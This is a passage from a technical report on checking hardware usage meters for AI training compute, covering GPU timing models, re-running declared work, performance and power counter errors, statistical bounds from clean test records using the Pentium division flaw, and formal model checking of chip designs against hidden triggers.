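### Predicting how long a program takes

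A model can give the right answer without predicting how long the chip takes to compute it. Huerta, Abaie Shoushtary and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores*, built a model of the GPU's core to predict how many clock cycles a program takes. They wrote very short programs in SASS, using an unofficial tool because Nvidia offers no official one, and read the chip's clock before and after a few instructions. In one experiment, a pair of instructions took five cycles when two of the registers they used had odd numbers, six when one was even and seven when both were. This showed how the chip divides its registers into banks, each of which can supply only a limited amount of data at once.

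They also found that the chip relies on the compiler to set how long an instruction waits for an earlier result. If the wait is too short, the instruction uses the old value and produces a wrong answer. A tester who writes SASS by hand could easily mistake this for a fault in the chip.

Across 143 benchmark programs on the RTX A6000, a workstation card, the model's predictions were off by an average of 13.98 per cent, compared with 32.22 per cent for an older simulator. The new model's worst error was below 62 per cent, while the older simulator's was 543 per cent. On four other cards, the new model's average error was between 17 and 20 per cent. None of the five cards was a data-centre chip such as the H100.

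Papers on timing models often report the correlation between predicted and measured performance, which can be high even when the predictions are far off. A model that always predicted twice the true time would have a perfect correlation. Raihan and his colleagues reported a correlation of 99.6 per cent for their 2018 model of Volta. The older simulator had a correlation of 0.97 on the RTX A6000 despite its 32 per cent error.

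A verifier might want to predict running times to spot undeclared work. If a declared job should take 26 days but kept the chips busy for 30, the prover may have used the other four days for something else. The model's average error of 14 per cent is too large for this, because over a 30-day job it comes to about four days. In that time, 10,000 chips with the example meter could do 3.6 × 10^24 operations, over a third of the EU threshold. The model is therefore more useful for explaining an odd timing than for setting a limit. If the verifier can get a real chip of the same type, it would be better to time part of the job on that chip.

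### Re-running declared work

Exact arithmetic allows a stricter kind of check, in which the verifier repeats part of the work that the prover says it did. This has a possible use in treaties, but the technical procedure is the same whoever carries it out:

1. The prover records the state of the model at regular points in training, along with the data, the program, the software versions and any random numbers used.
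2. It gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of the records, so that it can't change them later.
3. The verifier picks a stretch of training at random and receives the records for it.
4. The verifier starts from the recorded state, repeats the work and compares the final state with the prover's.

If the verifier can reproduce the chip's arithmetic exactly, any differing bit needs an explanation. Otherwise, it has to allow for differences in rounding. That may be fine for one training step, but small differences grow over many steps. Yang and colleagues cite research in which two training runs that differed only by effects of this size produced meaningfully different models. A tolerance wide enough to accept honest runs of that length could also hide a dishonest one.

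The prover has to keep the order of addition fixed for this to work, which usually slows the computation. One earlier project lost about 20 per cent of its matrix-multiplication speed this way. Yang and colleagues' programs ran at 56 to 93 per cent of the speed of cuBLAS on large matrices. The Chinese company DeepSeek has reportedly made the whole training process for its V4 model repeatable to the last bit, so the approach seems practical at the largest scale. The prover may object more strongly to handing over its model and data than to the loss of speed.

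A verifier could use the software models of tensor cores to check single entries of a matrix product on hardware it already trusts. The models are far too slow to repeat a training run, but each entry depends on only one row and one column. If these have 8,192 numbers each, an H100 adds the products in 512 groups of 16, a calculation that an ordinary laptop could easily repeat. The verifier would choose the entry only after the prover had committed to its records, and would need to know how the library had grouped the sum.

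A mismatch would show that the records don't describe what the declared chip and software normally do, but not that the chip had violated its specification. Nvidia never specified the rounding, and a model inferred from how chips behave can't replace a specification.

The models also do not describe the meter. If the example meter missed every tenth matrix instruction, the matrix unit would still produce the right sums, so every re-run would match even though the signed total was 10 per cent too low. The re-run could help to reveal this if the verifier also counted the matrix instructions in the declared work and compared the count with the rise in the prover's meter. But a prover could also do undeclared training between two declared jobs. The verifier would have no record of that work to re-run, so only a reliable count would show that the chip had done it.

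## Checking the counters that measure use

Processors have had performance counters since the 1980s, and researchers have checked many of them by running programs whose correct counts they already knew. The example meter doesn't exist, but a verifier could check a usage meter in the same way, and should look for the same errors found in performance counters.

### How a counter produces a number

According to Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) in *CounterPoint*, modern Intel-style processors offer thousands of events but typically have only 4 to 8 physical counters to record them, so they can count only a few kinds at once. Each core on Intel's chips has three counters for fixed events, such as completed instructions, and four that the operating system can assign by writing to special registers, according to Das, Werner and colleagues in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using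 Hardware Performance Counters for Security*. Software can read a counter at any time (polling). It can also have the chip interrupt it after, say, every 512,000 completed instructions and read the other counters then (sampling).

A usage meter needs its own counter. If someone asks for more events than there are counters, the counters switch between them and the software estimates the totals. It might count matrix instructions for one millisecond in every four and multiply the result by four. This works for steady activity, but suppose a program completes 100 million matrix instructions in a one-millisecond burst. The software reports 400 million if the burst falls in the millisecond it was counting, and zero if it doesn't. Lindsay and colleagues found that on Intel's Haswell design, once 19 events were active, this noise kept them from telling with 99 per cent confidence whether the counts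 broke a rule they were testing.

On a GPU, the driver (the operating system's software for controlling the chip) usually turns the counts into averages before anyone sees them. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) explains one of Nvidia's interfaces. A program takes two samples at least 100 milliseconds apart, and the software calculates averages for the time between them. The counters run continuously, so short bursts of activity still affect the averages. But the program can't retrieve the raw counts, so a verifier using this interface would have to trust the software's arithmetic.

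### What "utilization" means

The H100's counters also cover traffic between chips and with the rest of the computer, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But many of the figures in Nvidia's monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), are fractions of time. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* defines "GPU utilization" as the percentage of time when at least one program was running on the GPU. Nvidia defines a similar figure, graphics engine activity, as the fraction of time when any portion of the graphics or compute engines was active.

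"Any portion" can be very small. For example, a program might keep just one core busy with ordinary additions for a second on a GPU with 100 cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The other two definitions below follow Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics* and the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*.

| Figure | What it measures | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Time with any program running | 100% |
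| SM active | Cycles in which a core has work assigned, averaged over all cores | 1% |
| Tensor active | Cycles in which the matrix units are busy | 0% |

Tensor activity is the closest of these to training compute, but converting it to operations requires assumptions about how the chip was running. A reading of 40 per cent for an hour on the example chip suggests 1.44 × 10^18 operations, if every busy cycle did the maximum work at full clock speed. If the chip was running at half speed to save power, it did only 7.2 × 10^17. Many chips also process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same reading could mean twice as many operations if the chip was using 8-bit numbers.

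Counters with almost the same name may also measure different things. According to an answer on Nvidia's developer forum, one tensor-core counter in recent chips records busy cycles once for each core, while another records them separately in each of the core's four sections. The first can read slightly higher because the circuits it measures also handle some instructions that don't multiply matrices. A specification that lists only "tensor activity" therefore leaves it unclear which counter to use.

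### Programs with a known count

Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2021) report the most thorough check of ordinary counters in *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*. Their slides for the 2013 version illustrate the method with a small program that executes exactly 10 million instructions. Three instructions set it up, a two-instruction loop runs 4,999,997 times, and three more instructions end the program.

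For the main experiment, they hand-wrote a program that executes 226,990,030 instructions, so that no compiler could change the number. They checked the expected count with a tool that counts instructions in software, then ran the program ten times on each of eleven Intel and AMD processors. When a counter gave the wrong total, they removed parts of the program until they found the instruction responsible.

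Most of the counters added one extra count for every hardware interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause a program and deal with something else. This is probably because the instruction ending the interrupt finishes just after the processor has returned to the program, so the chip counts it as part of the program. Other errors depended on which instructions the program used. On the Pentium D, an older Intel chip, a common instruction raised the total by up to 2 per cent on some standard benchmarks.

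A verifier would worry more about undercounts than overcounts. On Intel's Nehalem processors, the counter for memory loads missed three vector instructions when they read from memory. A program could use those instructions to read any amount of data without increasing the count.

Counters for arithmetic can give very different totals for the same program. In one case, the "multiplies" counter read 600,024 on a Haswell processor and about 70 million on an AMD processor. Neither chip was necessarily faulty, since some counters include only whole-number multiplications, some include floating-point ones, and some count certain instructions more than once. The documentation didn't always make clear what a counter included.

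Weaver and colleagues also tested larger programs on an Intel Core 2 processor. For one program, the readings stayed within 70 instructions of their average of 41.8 billion, but that average was 256 million (0.6 per cent) higher than the software count. Repeating the test would not have revealed the difference. The researchers had not fully explained such differences, some of which seemed to come from the programs themselves. Small programs whose exact counts are known are better for finding the cause of an error.

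### Calibrating the example meter

For the example meter, a suitable test program multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices:

```
Operations:    2 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096  =  137,438,953,472   (about 1.37 × 10^11)
Instructions:  137,438,953,472 / 4,096    =       33,554,432
```

The chip finishes this multiplication in 0.14 milliseconds, but the meter reports only once an hour. The tester should first leave the chip idle for an hour, in case other software is using the matrix unit, and then run the multiplication a million times. The count should rise by exactly 33,554,432,000,000. The specification allows no error while the power stays on, so even a reading one lower is a failure.

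The formula for operations is reliable only when the matrices fit the hardware. The chip's matrix instruction always multiplies a 16-by-16 matrix by a 16-by-8 one, so software fills any unused places with zeros (padding). Many programs also work in larger blocks, such as 128 by 128, and pad the result to a whole number of blocks.

| Task | Matrix instructions | Metered operations compared with the formula |
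|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 | Equal |
| 4,097 × 4,097 × 4,097, padded to fit the instruction | 33,883,137 | 0.9% more |
| The same, with the result padded to 128-by-128 blocks | 35,823,744 | 6.7% more |
| A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix times a single column | 65,536 | 8 times as many |
| 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096, discarded and recomputed | 67,108,864 | Twice as many |
| 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 by Strassen's method | 29,360,128 | 12.5% fewer |

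Strassen's method splits each matrix into quarters and combines them with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, but needs some extra additions. The meter is right in every row of the table, because it counts the instructions that the chip completed. The tester therefore has to get the expected number from the compiled program, especially since Nvidia's translation into chip instructions can change that number. Nvidia supplies a program, dcgmproftester, that produces controlled activity for validating its metrics. It would be a convenient first check, but a verifier should also write programs that the chipmaker hasn't seen.

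The tester then changes one condition at a time:

| Change | Correct result | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Use 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers | The count for each compiled program, in the right subtotal | The meter misses a format or puts it in the wrong subtotal |
| Run at the lowest and highest clock speeds | The same count | The meter estimates work from elapsed time |
| Interrupt the program 100 and then 10,000 times a second | The same count | Each interrupt adds or loses instructions |
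| Restart the driver, then reset the chip with the power on | The count carries on from its last value | Work since the last save disappears |
| Cut the power | The last saved count plus 8.8 × 10^14 | The meter restarts from too low a value |
| Run two programs at once | The sum of their separate counts | Updates collide, or one program goes uncounted |

A verifier who finds a mismatch should do more runs at intermediate settings, because the pattern of mismatches often reveals the cause. If each interrupt makes the counter miss one instruction, 10,000 interrupts a second would hide only one instruction in 24 million at full speed, which a verifier could tolerate. But if each interrupt erased the previous 50 microseconds of counting, the same rate would hide half the work, and a prover could exploit this by interrupting the chip on purpose.

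Running two programs at once is worth testing because ordinary counters don't record which program caused an event, as *Accuracy of Performance Counter Measurements* (2009) notes, so the operating system has to save and restore the counts whenever it switches programs. Dividing a GPU among several users causes similar errors. In 2024, a user of Nvidia's developer forum reported core activity above 100 per cent on an A100 divided in this way. Such a reading is obviously wrong, but only a program with a known count would reveal that a reading of 50 per cent should have been 60.

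Calibration programs are also easy to recognise. A prover could build a meter that counts correctly during long runs of identical multiplications and undercounts everything else. The verifier therefore also needs a way to check the meter while the chip does its normal work.

### Energy as a second measurement

A busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one, so energy use gives a rough check on the count. Most researchers measure energy use with the GPU's own power sensor. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested this sensor on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. They had physical access to about 20 of these, so they could inspect them or compare their readings with an external meter. They ran a program that alternated between heavy work and idleness at a controlled rate to see how the sensor converted changing power into readings.

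On the A100 and H100, the sensor averaged power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. Readings for one program that ran for about a third of a second on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on when the sensor took its measurements. On many other recent cards, the averaging period changed with the driver. It was one second in older versions, 100 milliseconds in version 530, and one second again by default in later versions. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with a CPU, the "instant" GPU reading also included the CPU's power.

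Running each of nine realistic programs once and accepting the sensor's figures gave an average energy error of 39.27 per cent. Repeating each program for at least 5 seconds or 32 times, inserting short delays where the sensor had gaps, and discarding the first readings reduced the error to 4.89 per cent. Most of the remaining error came from the sensor's components, whose error was roughly 5 per cent of the power, or up to 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. Nvidia had claimed in its documentation that the sensor was accurate to within 5 watts. The external meter's measurement of current could also be off by half an ampere, which is 4 per cent at 150 watts but less than 1 per cent at 700.

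Suppose the chip with the example meter uses 100 watts when idle and 700 at full speed, with power rising in proportion to the work. A report of 10^21 operations in 30 days implies that the chip ran at 39 per cent of capacity and averaged 331 watts. A 5 per cent error in measuring that power is 17 watts, equivalent to about 7 × 10^19 operations, or 7 per cent of the reported total. The verifier would notice if the meter had missed half the work, because the chip would have averaged 563 watts. If the meter had missed 5 per cent, the average would be only 12 watts higher than expected, which the sensor error could hide.

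The real margin is wider, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the clock speed and how often the chip fetches data from memory. The verifier can narrow the margin by measuring power during calibration runs that resemble the declared work. Over a month, errors from the sensor's gaps should mostly average out, unless a user times the work to fall inside them. The user can't choose when the 25-millisecond window starts, but could probably infer it from the readings.

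An external meter on the power supply, controlled by the verifier, would be safer. It would also give readings more often, since Nvidia's sensors update only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). A meter for the whole building would be harder to evade, but it would also measure the power used by cooling, storage and ordinary processors, so a few altered chips might not stand out.

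Energy measurements don't show what the work was for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that AI training can produce power readings much like those of a climate simulation, and reports finding no study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

### Checking the count against traffic

Memory traffic is less directly related to the number of operations. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers requires reading both and writing the result, at least 101 million bytes in total, or about 1,365 operations per byte. Multiplying one of the matrices by a single column requires reading 34 million bytes for 34 million operations, or one operation per byte. A program can also keep small matrices inside the chip and multiply them for hours with almost no memory traffic. The ratio of operations to bytes is therefore useful only if the verifier knows what program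 was running and has measured its normal traffic.

Network traffic has a similar problem. In the simplest form of large-scale training, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. After each step, the chips combine the adjustments they calculated. With 16-bit numbers and a common way of combining them, each chip sends about 4 bytes per parameter per step. It does about 6 operations per parameter for each token. A chip that processes 10,000 tokens per step therefore does about 15,000 operations for every byte it sends, and one that processes 20,000 does about 30,000. A verifier who estimated operations from traffic using the wrong batch size could be wrong by a factor of two.

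Traffic counters also need calibration. According to the monitoring company Datadog, Nvidia's counter for data arriving from the rest of the computer includes packet headers, so it will read higher than the size of the data.

Counters inside the chip can provide a more exact check on each other. Lindsay and colleagues have an expert list every path that an operation can take through part of a processor, along with the counters that each path increases. Their software then works out which combinations of readings are possible. For a matrix unit with counters for instructions started, completed and aborted, the list would be short:

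```
                               started   completed   aborted
Path 1: instruction completes     1          1          0
Path 2: instruction aborts        1          0          1

So, once all instructions have ended:  started = completed + aborted
```

If the counters read 1,000 instructions started, 900 completed and none aborted, the two listed paths, completing and aborting, can't account for these readings. Either at least one counter is wrong, perhaps because the completion counter missed 100 instructions, or instructions can take a path that isn't on the list.

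Researchers tried this on the part of the Haswell processor that translates memory addresses, using about 20 million samples. Their first description of the hardware implied 31 rules for the counter readings, and the readings broke eight of them. For example, a common assumption was that the processor checks a certain cache once during each address lookup, so misses in that cache couldn't outnumber lookups. The readings showed more misses than lookups, probably because the processor checks the cache before the lookup begins and sometimes gives up before starting it.

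Other readings showed lookups that seemed to finish without accessing memory. This could mean that the processor has a hidden cache or that the counter missed the accesses, and the readings alone couldn't show which. Lindsay and colleagues have so far studied only ordinary processors and leave AI chips to future work. The method would also fail to detect a deliberate undercount if the prover altered all the related counters consistently.

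### Counters that the user can change

A counter's accuracy matters less than who can change its reading. Suppose one counter always misses exactly one matrix instruction in ten, while another counts perfectly but the chip's owner can reset it to zero. The second does better in every calibration test, but the verifier can't know how much work the owner has erased from it. The verifier can correct the first counter's reading by multiplying it by 10/9.

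Existing counters are mostly of the second kind. On Intel's chips, the operating system chooses which events to count and can write to the counters' registers, so whoever controls the operating system can switch a counter to a different event or overwrite its value. Das and colleagues showed that an attacker can manipulate counters to get past security software that relies on them. They also reviewed 41 security papers that used counters and found that only four acknowledged that readings can vary from run to run.

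*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes adapted GPU counters as the weakest design against an adversary, who can reach them through firmware interfaces. Collecting the readings centrally doesn't solve this. Nvidia has a service that collects them from large numbers of machines, but according to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the service's software runs on the machines themselves, where the owner could interfere with it.

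Owners can also alter power readings. Many GPUs measure current from the small voltage across a resistor. Yang, Adámek and Armour mention that some overclockers, who run chips faster than the manufacturer intends, bypass this resistor to let the card draw more than its normal power limit. The bypass makes the sensor read too low.

After calibration, a separate test checks whether a user can control the counter. The tester gets full administrator rights and starts the million multiplications again. While they run, the tester tries to stop the counter, write zero to it, assign it another event, replace the driver and switch the chip into debug mode. The total should still be 33,554,432,000,000. If any of these attempts lowers it, the counter fails, even if it was accurate during calibration. If none does, the tester has ruled out the obvious methods, but a prover with more time or better documentation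 may know of others.

A cloud company that rents out chips can keep control of the operating system and stop its customers from changing the counters, so ordinary counters might be good enough for measuring customers' use. A regulator checking the cloud company could not rely on them, because the company can change every reading.

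## Calculating what a clean test record shows

Suppose a tester has run three billion tests on a chip, and the chip has matched the model on every one. Those tests would almost certainly have revealed a fault that affects one test in a thousand, but probably not one that affects one in a trillion. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

### The rule of three

Call the chance that a single test fails *p*, and assume that the tests are independent. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester looks for the value of *p* that would make a clean record a 1-in-20 event:

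```
(1 - p)^n       =  0.05
n × ln(1 - p)   =  ln 0.05  =  -2.996
ln(1 - p)       ≈  -p            (for small p)
p               ≈  3/n
```

After *n* tests with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a tester would get a clean record less than one time in 20. After 3 × 10^9 clean tests, the bound is 10^-9. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

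The *n* in the formula counts independent tests, which may be far fewer than the tests the chip has run. The calibration program for the example meter multiplies two matrices a million times, using 3.4 × 10^13 matrix instructions. If these were all independent tests, the bound would be 3 divided by that number, or 9 × 10^-14. But if the program uses the same two matrices each time, it repeats the same 33.6 million instructions, and a fault that depends on the data will appear in every repetition or in none. For such faults, the bound is no better than 9 × 10^-8. Any change to the chip or its firmware also resets *n* to zero, because the earlier tests were run on a different version.

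The tests must also be run under conditions like those in which the chip will be used. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) mentions early Intel 386 processors that multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly only at particular temperatures, voltages and clock speeds. A billion clean tests in a cool laboratory would not put an upper limit on the failure rate of such a chip in a hot data centre.

How low the bound needs to be depends on what a failure does. If each failure makes the example meter miss one instruction, a failure rate of one in 1,000 leaves 0.1 per cent of the work uncounted, and 3,000 clean tests are enough to rule out a higher rate. A fault that stops the meter until the next restart is much more serious. A busy chip completes 244 billion matrix instructions a second, so even if such a fault occurs only once in a trillion instructions, the meter would stop after about four seconds. To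 show that the meter stops less than once per year of full-speed running, the tester needs three chip-years without a stop. A thousand chips of the same design could provide that in about 26 hours.

### The Pentium division flaw

Intel's 1993 Pentium processor had a fault rare enough that a billion random tests could miss it. The chip did division by working out the answer two binary digits at a time, using a table of 2,048 entries. Five entries held 0 instead of 2. Intel blamed a script that copied the table into the chip, but *Intel's $475 million error*, which reconstructs the table from microscope images, blames a mathematical mistake in one of the table's boundaries.

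The chip reaches the five bad entries, out of 2,048, only after an unlikely series of steps, so errors are rarer than you might expect from that fraction. The divisor (the number on the bottom of the fraction) must begin with one of five patterns, and Edelman (1997) proves that six 1s must follow, in the fifth to tenth binary places. About one random divisor in 205 meets both conditions, and most divisions by those divisors still come out right.

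Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts the error rate for random pairs of numbers at 1.117 × 10^-10, or about one in nine billion. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, gives Intel's figure as 1.14 × 10^-10, which agrees with more than a trillion test cases that Intel ran. With a rate of one in nine billion, the chance of seeing at least one error is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n  ≈  1 - e^(-np)

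1 billion divisions      1 - e^(-1/9)  =  10%
9 billion divisions      1 - e^(-1)    =  63%
27 billion divisions     1 - e^(-3)    =  95%
```

A tester who ran a billion random divisions would therefore have missed the flaw nine times out of ten. Running 27 billion would have taken under four hours, since by Pratt's figures a Pentium does nine billion divisions in 75 minutes. The tester would also have needed the correct answers to check the results against, which a formal model running 53,000 instructions a second could have supplied in about six days.

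Random testing did find the Pentium's division flaw. Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* describes how Andreas Kaiser, who had read about the flaw online, ran roughly 25 billion random divisions in a day and found 23 errors. At a rate of one error in nine billion divisions, he should have found about three. He found more because he always divided 1 by a random number, and errors are more common among those divisions.

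Intel and IBM disagreed publicly about how often the error would occur. Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely, and estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) replied that everyday arithmetic produces, much more often than Intel assumed, divisors that can trigger the error. For example, a computer calculates 4.1 − 1.1 as slightly below 3, and numbers slightly below 3 contain the long run of binary 1s required for the error. IBM estimated one error per 100 million divisions and assumed far more divisions a day than Intel did, which gave an error every 24 days. Gwennap considered IBM's rate an extreme upper bound, and pointed out that IBM sold competing processors.

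Pratt found still higher rates with other inputs. In one experiment he started with the number 1 and kept combining the results at random, which gave 12 errors in 50 million divisions. In another he took whole numbers up to 100 and subtracted a millionth from each before dividing.

| How the tester chooses the numbers | Error rate | Divisions needed for a 95% chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Random bit patterns | 1 in 9 billion | 27 billion |
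| 1 divided by a random number (Kaiser) | 1 in 1.1 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Everyday decimal arithmetic (IBM's estimate) | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Random arithmetic starting from 1 (Pratt) | 1 in 4 million | 12 million |
| Whole numbers less a millionth (Pratt) | 1 in 400 | 1,200 |

The same flaw accounts for every row. The number of clean tests therefore means little unless the tester states how the tests were selected. A prover and a verifier could easily have the same argument that Intel and IBM had.

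More recently, Khattak and Mikaitis tested the tensor-core models on sums drawn from two standard probability distributions, plus some specially designed cases. A batch of 10 million sums with no mismatches puts an upper bound of 3 × 10^-7 on the mismatch rate for sums drawn from those distributions. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an H100 takes about 4.3 billion tensor-core sums, so the batch alone can't rule out about 1,300 mismatches in a single multiplication.

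### When the prover chooses the input

The failure rate for random inputs stops mattering once somebody knows an input that fails. Coe worked out from Kaiser's errors how the Pentium's divider operated, and predicted that dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 would produce an unusually large error. He had no Pentium, so he tried the division on one in a computer shop. Multiplying the answer by 3,145,727 gave a number 256 lower than 4,195,835. Every affected Pentium gets this division wrong every time, so a program that only repeats it always fails, even though the chip fails only about one in nine billion random tests.

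A prover who has built in a hidden trigger knows the failing input from the start. Suppose that the meter departs from its specification only when one particular 64-bit value appears, and that each test tries one random value:

```
Possible values:                            2^64  =  1.8 × 10^19
Chance of trying it in 10^12 tests:         10^12 / 2^64  =  5.4 × 10^-8
Tests needed for a 95% chance:              3 × 2^64  =  5.5 × 10^19
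```

A trillion random tests have about a one in 18 million chance of finding the trigger. At a billion tests a second, it would take about 1,750 years to reach a 95 per cent chance. That is three times as long as trying every value in order, because random tests repeat values.

The rule of three is still correct here. After 10^12 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10^-12, and the true rate for random inputs, 5 × 10^-20, is far below it. But the prover doesn't have to use random inputs. It can supply the value that triggers the failure whenever it has work to hide, so anywhere from none to all of its work could go uncounted.

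Deviations that depend on a history of events are even less likely to turn up by chance. If each event has probability *q* in a random test and the deviation needs *k* of them in a row, the probability falls to *q*^*k*. For ten events with a 1-in-100 chance each, that is 10^-20, even though a tester would often see each event on its own. Many test harnesses also reset the chip between tests, which erases any history. A test also can't trigger a deviation if the required history takes longer than the test.

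### Coverage and its limits

Coverage is the share of a model or design that a set of tests has exercised. Full branch coverage, for example, means the tests have taken every branch at least once. Such tests are very good at exposing rare cases that someone has written down, such as the `PACKUSWB` error that a solver's three tests caught. A tester who knew how the Pentium divided could have used only divisors with the dangerous patterns. About one in 44 million of those divisions would have failed, so 130 million tests would have been as likely to expose the flaw as 27 billion tests without that restriction.

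Pratt points out that if the designers believed no division could reach the five entries, they had no reason to write tests that tried to reach them. A coverage report could have excluded those entries and still shown 100 per cent. Random tests had a better chance of finding the flaw because they did not depend on that belief.

A test can also take a branch without revealing that the branch is wrong. For example, a test that runs a single matrix instruction covers the line in the meter's model that adds 1 to `count`, but a chip whose counter had only 32 bits would still pass.

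Testers can measure how much of a model of the chip their tests cover, but they can't see which circuits a test has used inside a finished chip. According to *SoK*, testing tools have to rely on imprecise indicators that software can read, such as performance counters. This is a problem if the tester is trying to check those counters. Even full coverage of the model is evidence only against accidental errors, because the model doesn't include deliberately hidden triggers.

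### Checks that also work against a prover

The verifier should choose the tests at random after the prover has handed over the chips, and keep the choice secret until the tests run. Otherwise, the prover could build a meter that counts correctly only during known test programs. If the meter undercounts in 1 per cent of the programs that the verifier might choose, 300 tests will catch it with 95 per cent probability. Those programs have to include realistic training, or the meter could distinguish tests from real work. Unpredictable tests won't find a meter that undercounts only in response to a narrow trigger, but they rule out easier ways to cheat.

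Tests during ordinary operation can catch even a narrow trigger, because the prover has to use the trigger to hide any computation. The 10,000 chips with the example meter can do 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. To hide 10^25 of these, the EU threshold, the prover would have to run chips at full speed with their meters stopped for 39 per cent of all chip-hours. If the verifier picks seven chip-hours at random and can tell whether the meter was right in each, it has a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one in which the meter was wrong. If the prover hides only a tenth as much, the verifier needs to check about 77 chip-hours for a 95 per cent chance.

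Re-running declared work can't expose undeclared work, so it is hard to tell whether the chip's meter was right. A power meter under the verifier's control would reveal that a chip was busy during an hour recorded as idle. But if the prover hid only a few per cent of the work in every hour, the power meter's error would mask it, however many hours the verifier checked.

Ordinary use without such a comparison is a poor test. Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped four to five million flawed Pentiums, yet *Intel's $475 million error* finds only one person who seems to have noticed the flaw in actual use, the mathematician Thomas Nicely. He was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers. According to *The Pentium Problem*, Nicely saw that his total disagreed with theory, and got the right answer from the same program on an older Intel processor.

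If a mechanism is small, a tester may be able to test every possible input. A circuit with 16 bits of input and no memory has 65,536 cases, and testing them all takes a fraction of a second. Simplicity also leaves fewer chances for honest mistakes. Intel repaired the Pentium by putting 2 in every unused entry of its division table, so nobody had to work out which entries a division could reach. The new table was also simpler to build, with 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112.

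Against a prover, this works only if the mechanism is as small as specified. A meter whose only input is a signal that a matrix instruction has completed can't react to a number in a register, because the number never reaches it. The verifier still has to establish that the meter has no other connections and that the circuit sending the signal reports completed instructions accurately. A proof can cover all inputs and histories, including those that would activate a trigger, but it applies to the design, not the chip. Pratt adds that proofs checked by hand create false confidence, so a computer should check them.

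### Whether testing is still worthwhile

Tests are a cheap way to find unintentional errors, which a new meter will probably have, whoever makes it. Intel wanted the Pentium to work, but its 1995 list of known flaws in the chip still had 21 entries. Testing is therefore useful even if a prover can always put a deviation where random tests won't find it.

Without tests, a prover could cheat without a hidden trigger. It could supply a meter that counted only every second instruction, or ignored 8-bit arithmetic, and nobody would know. A few hundred unpredictable tests rule out such crude cheating. The prover then has to alter the chip or its firmware so narrowly that it still passes every test, and trigger the deviation whenever there is work to hide. This cheating requires more people to know about it and leaves more traces, such as unexplained circuits in the design or electricity use that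 doesn't match the reports. A company that buys its chips might not manage this without the chipmaker's help.

A state that designs and manufactures its own chips could probably build in a trigger that even a trillion tests would be unlikely to set off. Going from a billion clean tests to a trillion therefore adds almost no evidence that such a state's chips have no trigger, and the verifier would do better to spend the money on examining the design and taking chips apart.

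## Checking the design and the manufactured chips

A hidden trigger that random tests would almost certainly miss is much easier to find in the RTL code, because the code has to contain either the value that activates the trigger or a circuit that calculates that value. A verifier with access to the code can check it with tools that chip designers already use.

### Every input, for a limited time

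A model checker is a program that searches for any input that makes a design break a stated rule. In bounded model checking, it turns the design into formulas, with new variables for each clock cycle, and passes the formulas to a solver. Charvat, Smrcka and Vojnar use this method to compare a processor's RTL design with its ISA model, instruction by instruction. If the solver finds no input on which the two differ, they agree on every input, but only for the number of cycles that the formulas cover.

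The limit on cycles matters if somebody has hidden a trigger. In the meter below, `done` signals that a matrix instruction has completed, `r5` is an ordinary register, and K is a number the prover has chosen:

```
After a reset:  wait = 0, count = 0

Every clock cycle:
    if done, and not (wait = 1,000,000 and r5 = K):
        count := count + 1
    if wait < 1,000,000:
        wait := wait + 1
```

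Without `wait`, the solver would soon find the fault by loading K into `r5` and completing a matrix instruction. But `wait` disables the trigger for the first million cycles, which is a thousandth of a second on a chip running at a billion cycles a second. So a check of the first 50 cycles after a reset will find nothing wrong.

The verifier can avoid this problem by letting the solver choose the starting state too. The solver then sets `wait` to 1,000,000 and `r5` to K, and the count fails to rise on the next instruction. But the solver may also choose states that the chip can never reach. Suppose a correctly designed meter keeps a second copy of its count and stops with a warning if the two copies differ. The solver will start with two different copies and report that the meter has stopped counting.

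An engineer can remove this false alarm by proving that the copies are equal after a reset, and that if they are equal before a clock cycle, they are still equal after it. The solver can then ignore every state in which they differ. Such a fact is called an invariant, and with enough invariants the check becomes a proof that covers runs of any length. Finding them should be manageable for a meter, which has few registers, but it is usually the step that stalls the verification of a whole processor, which has a great many.

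### What the checkers found

Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, describe how Arm applied bounded model checking to its own products. They translated Arm's machine-readable specification into Verilog, a language for RTL designs, so that a commercial model checker could load it alongside the processor. The rule for an addition is short:

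```
If the instruction now completing is ADD d, n, m:
    R[d] afterwards  =  R[n] before + R[m] before
```

Applying the rule is harder, because a processor has several instructions in progress at once and its registers may be spread over different stages of the work. For each processor, engineers wrote code that picks out the register values just before and just after an instruction completes. They also had to carry a copy of the instruction's bits through the design, since a processor normally discards them soon after decoding. They then split the verification into thousands of small checks, with separate checks for each class of instruction, and ran them on a large computer cluster.

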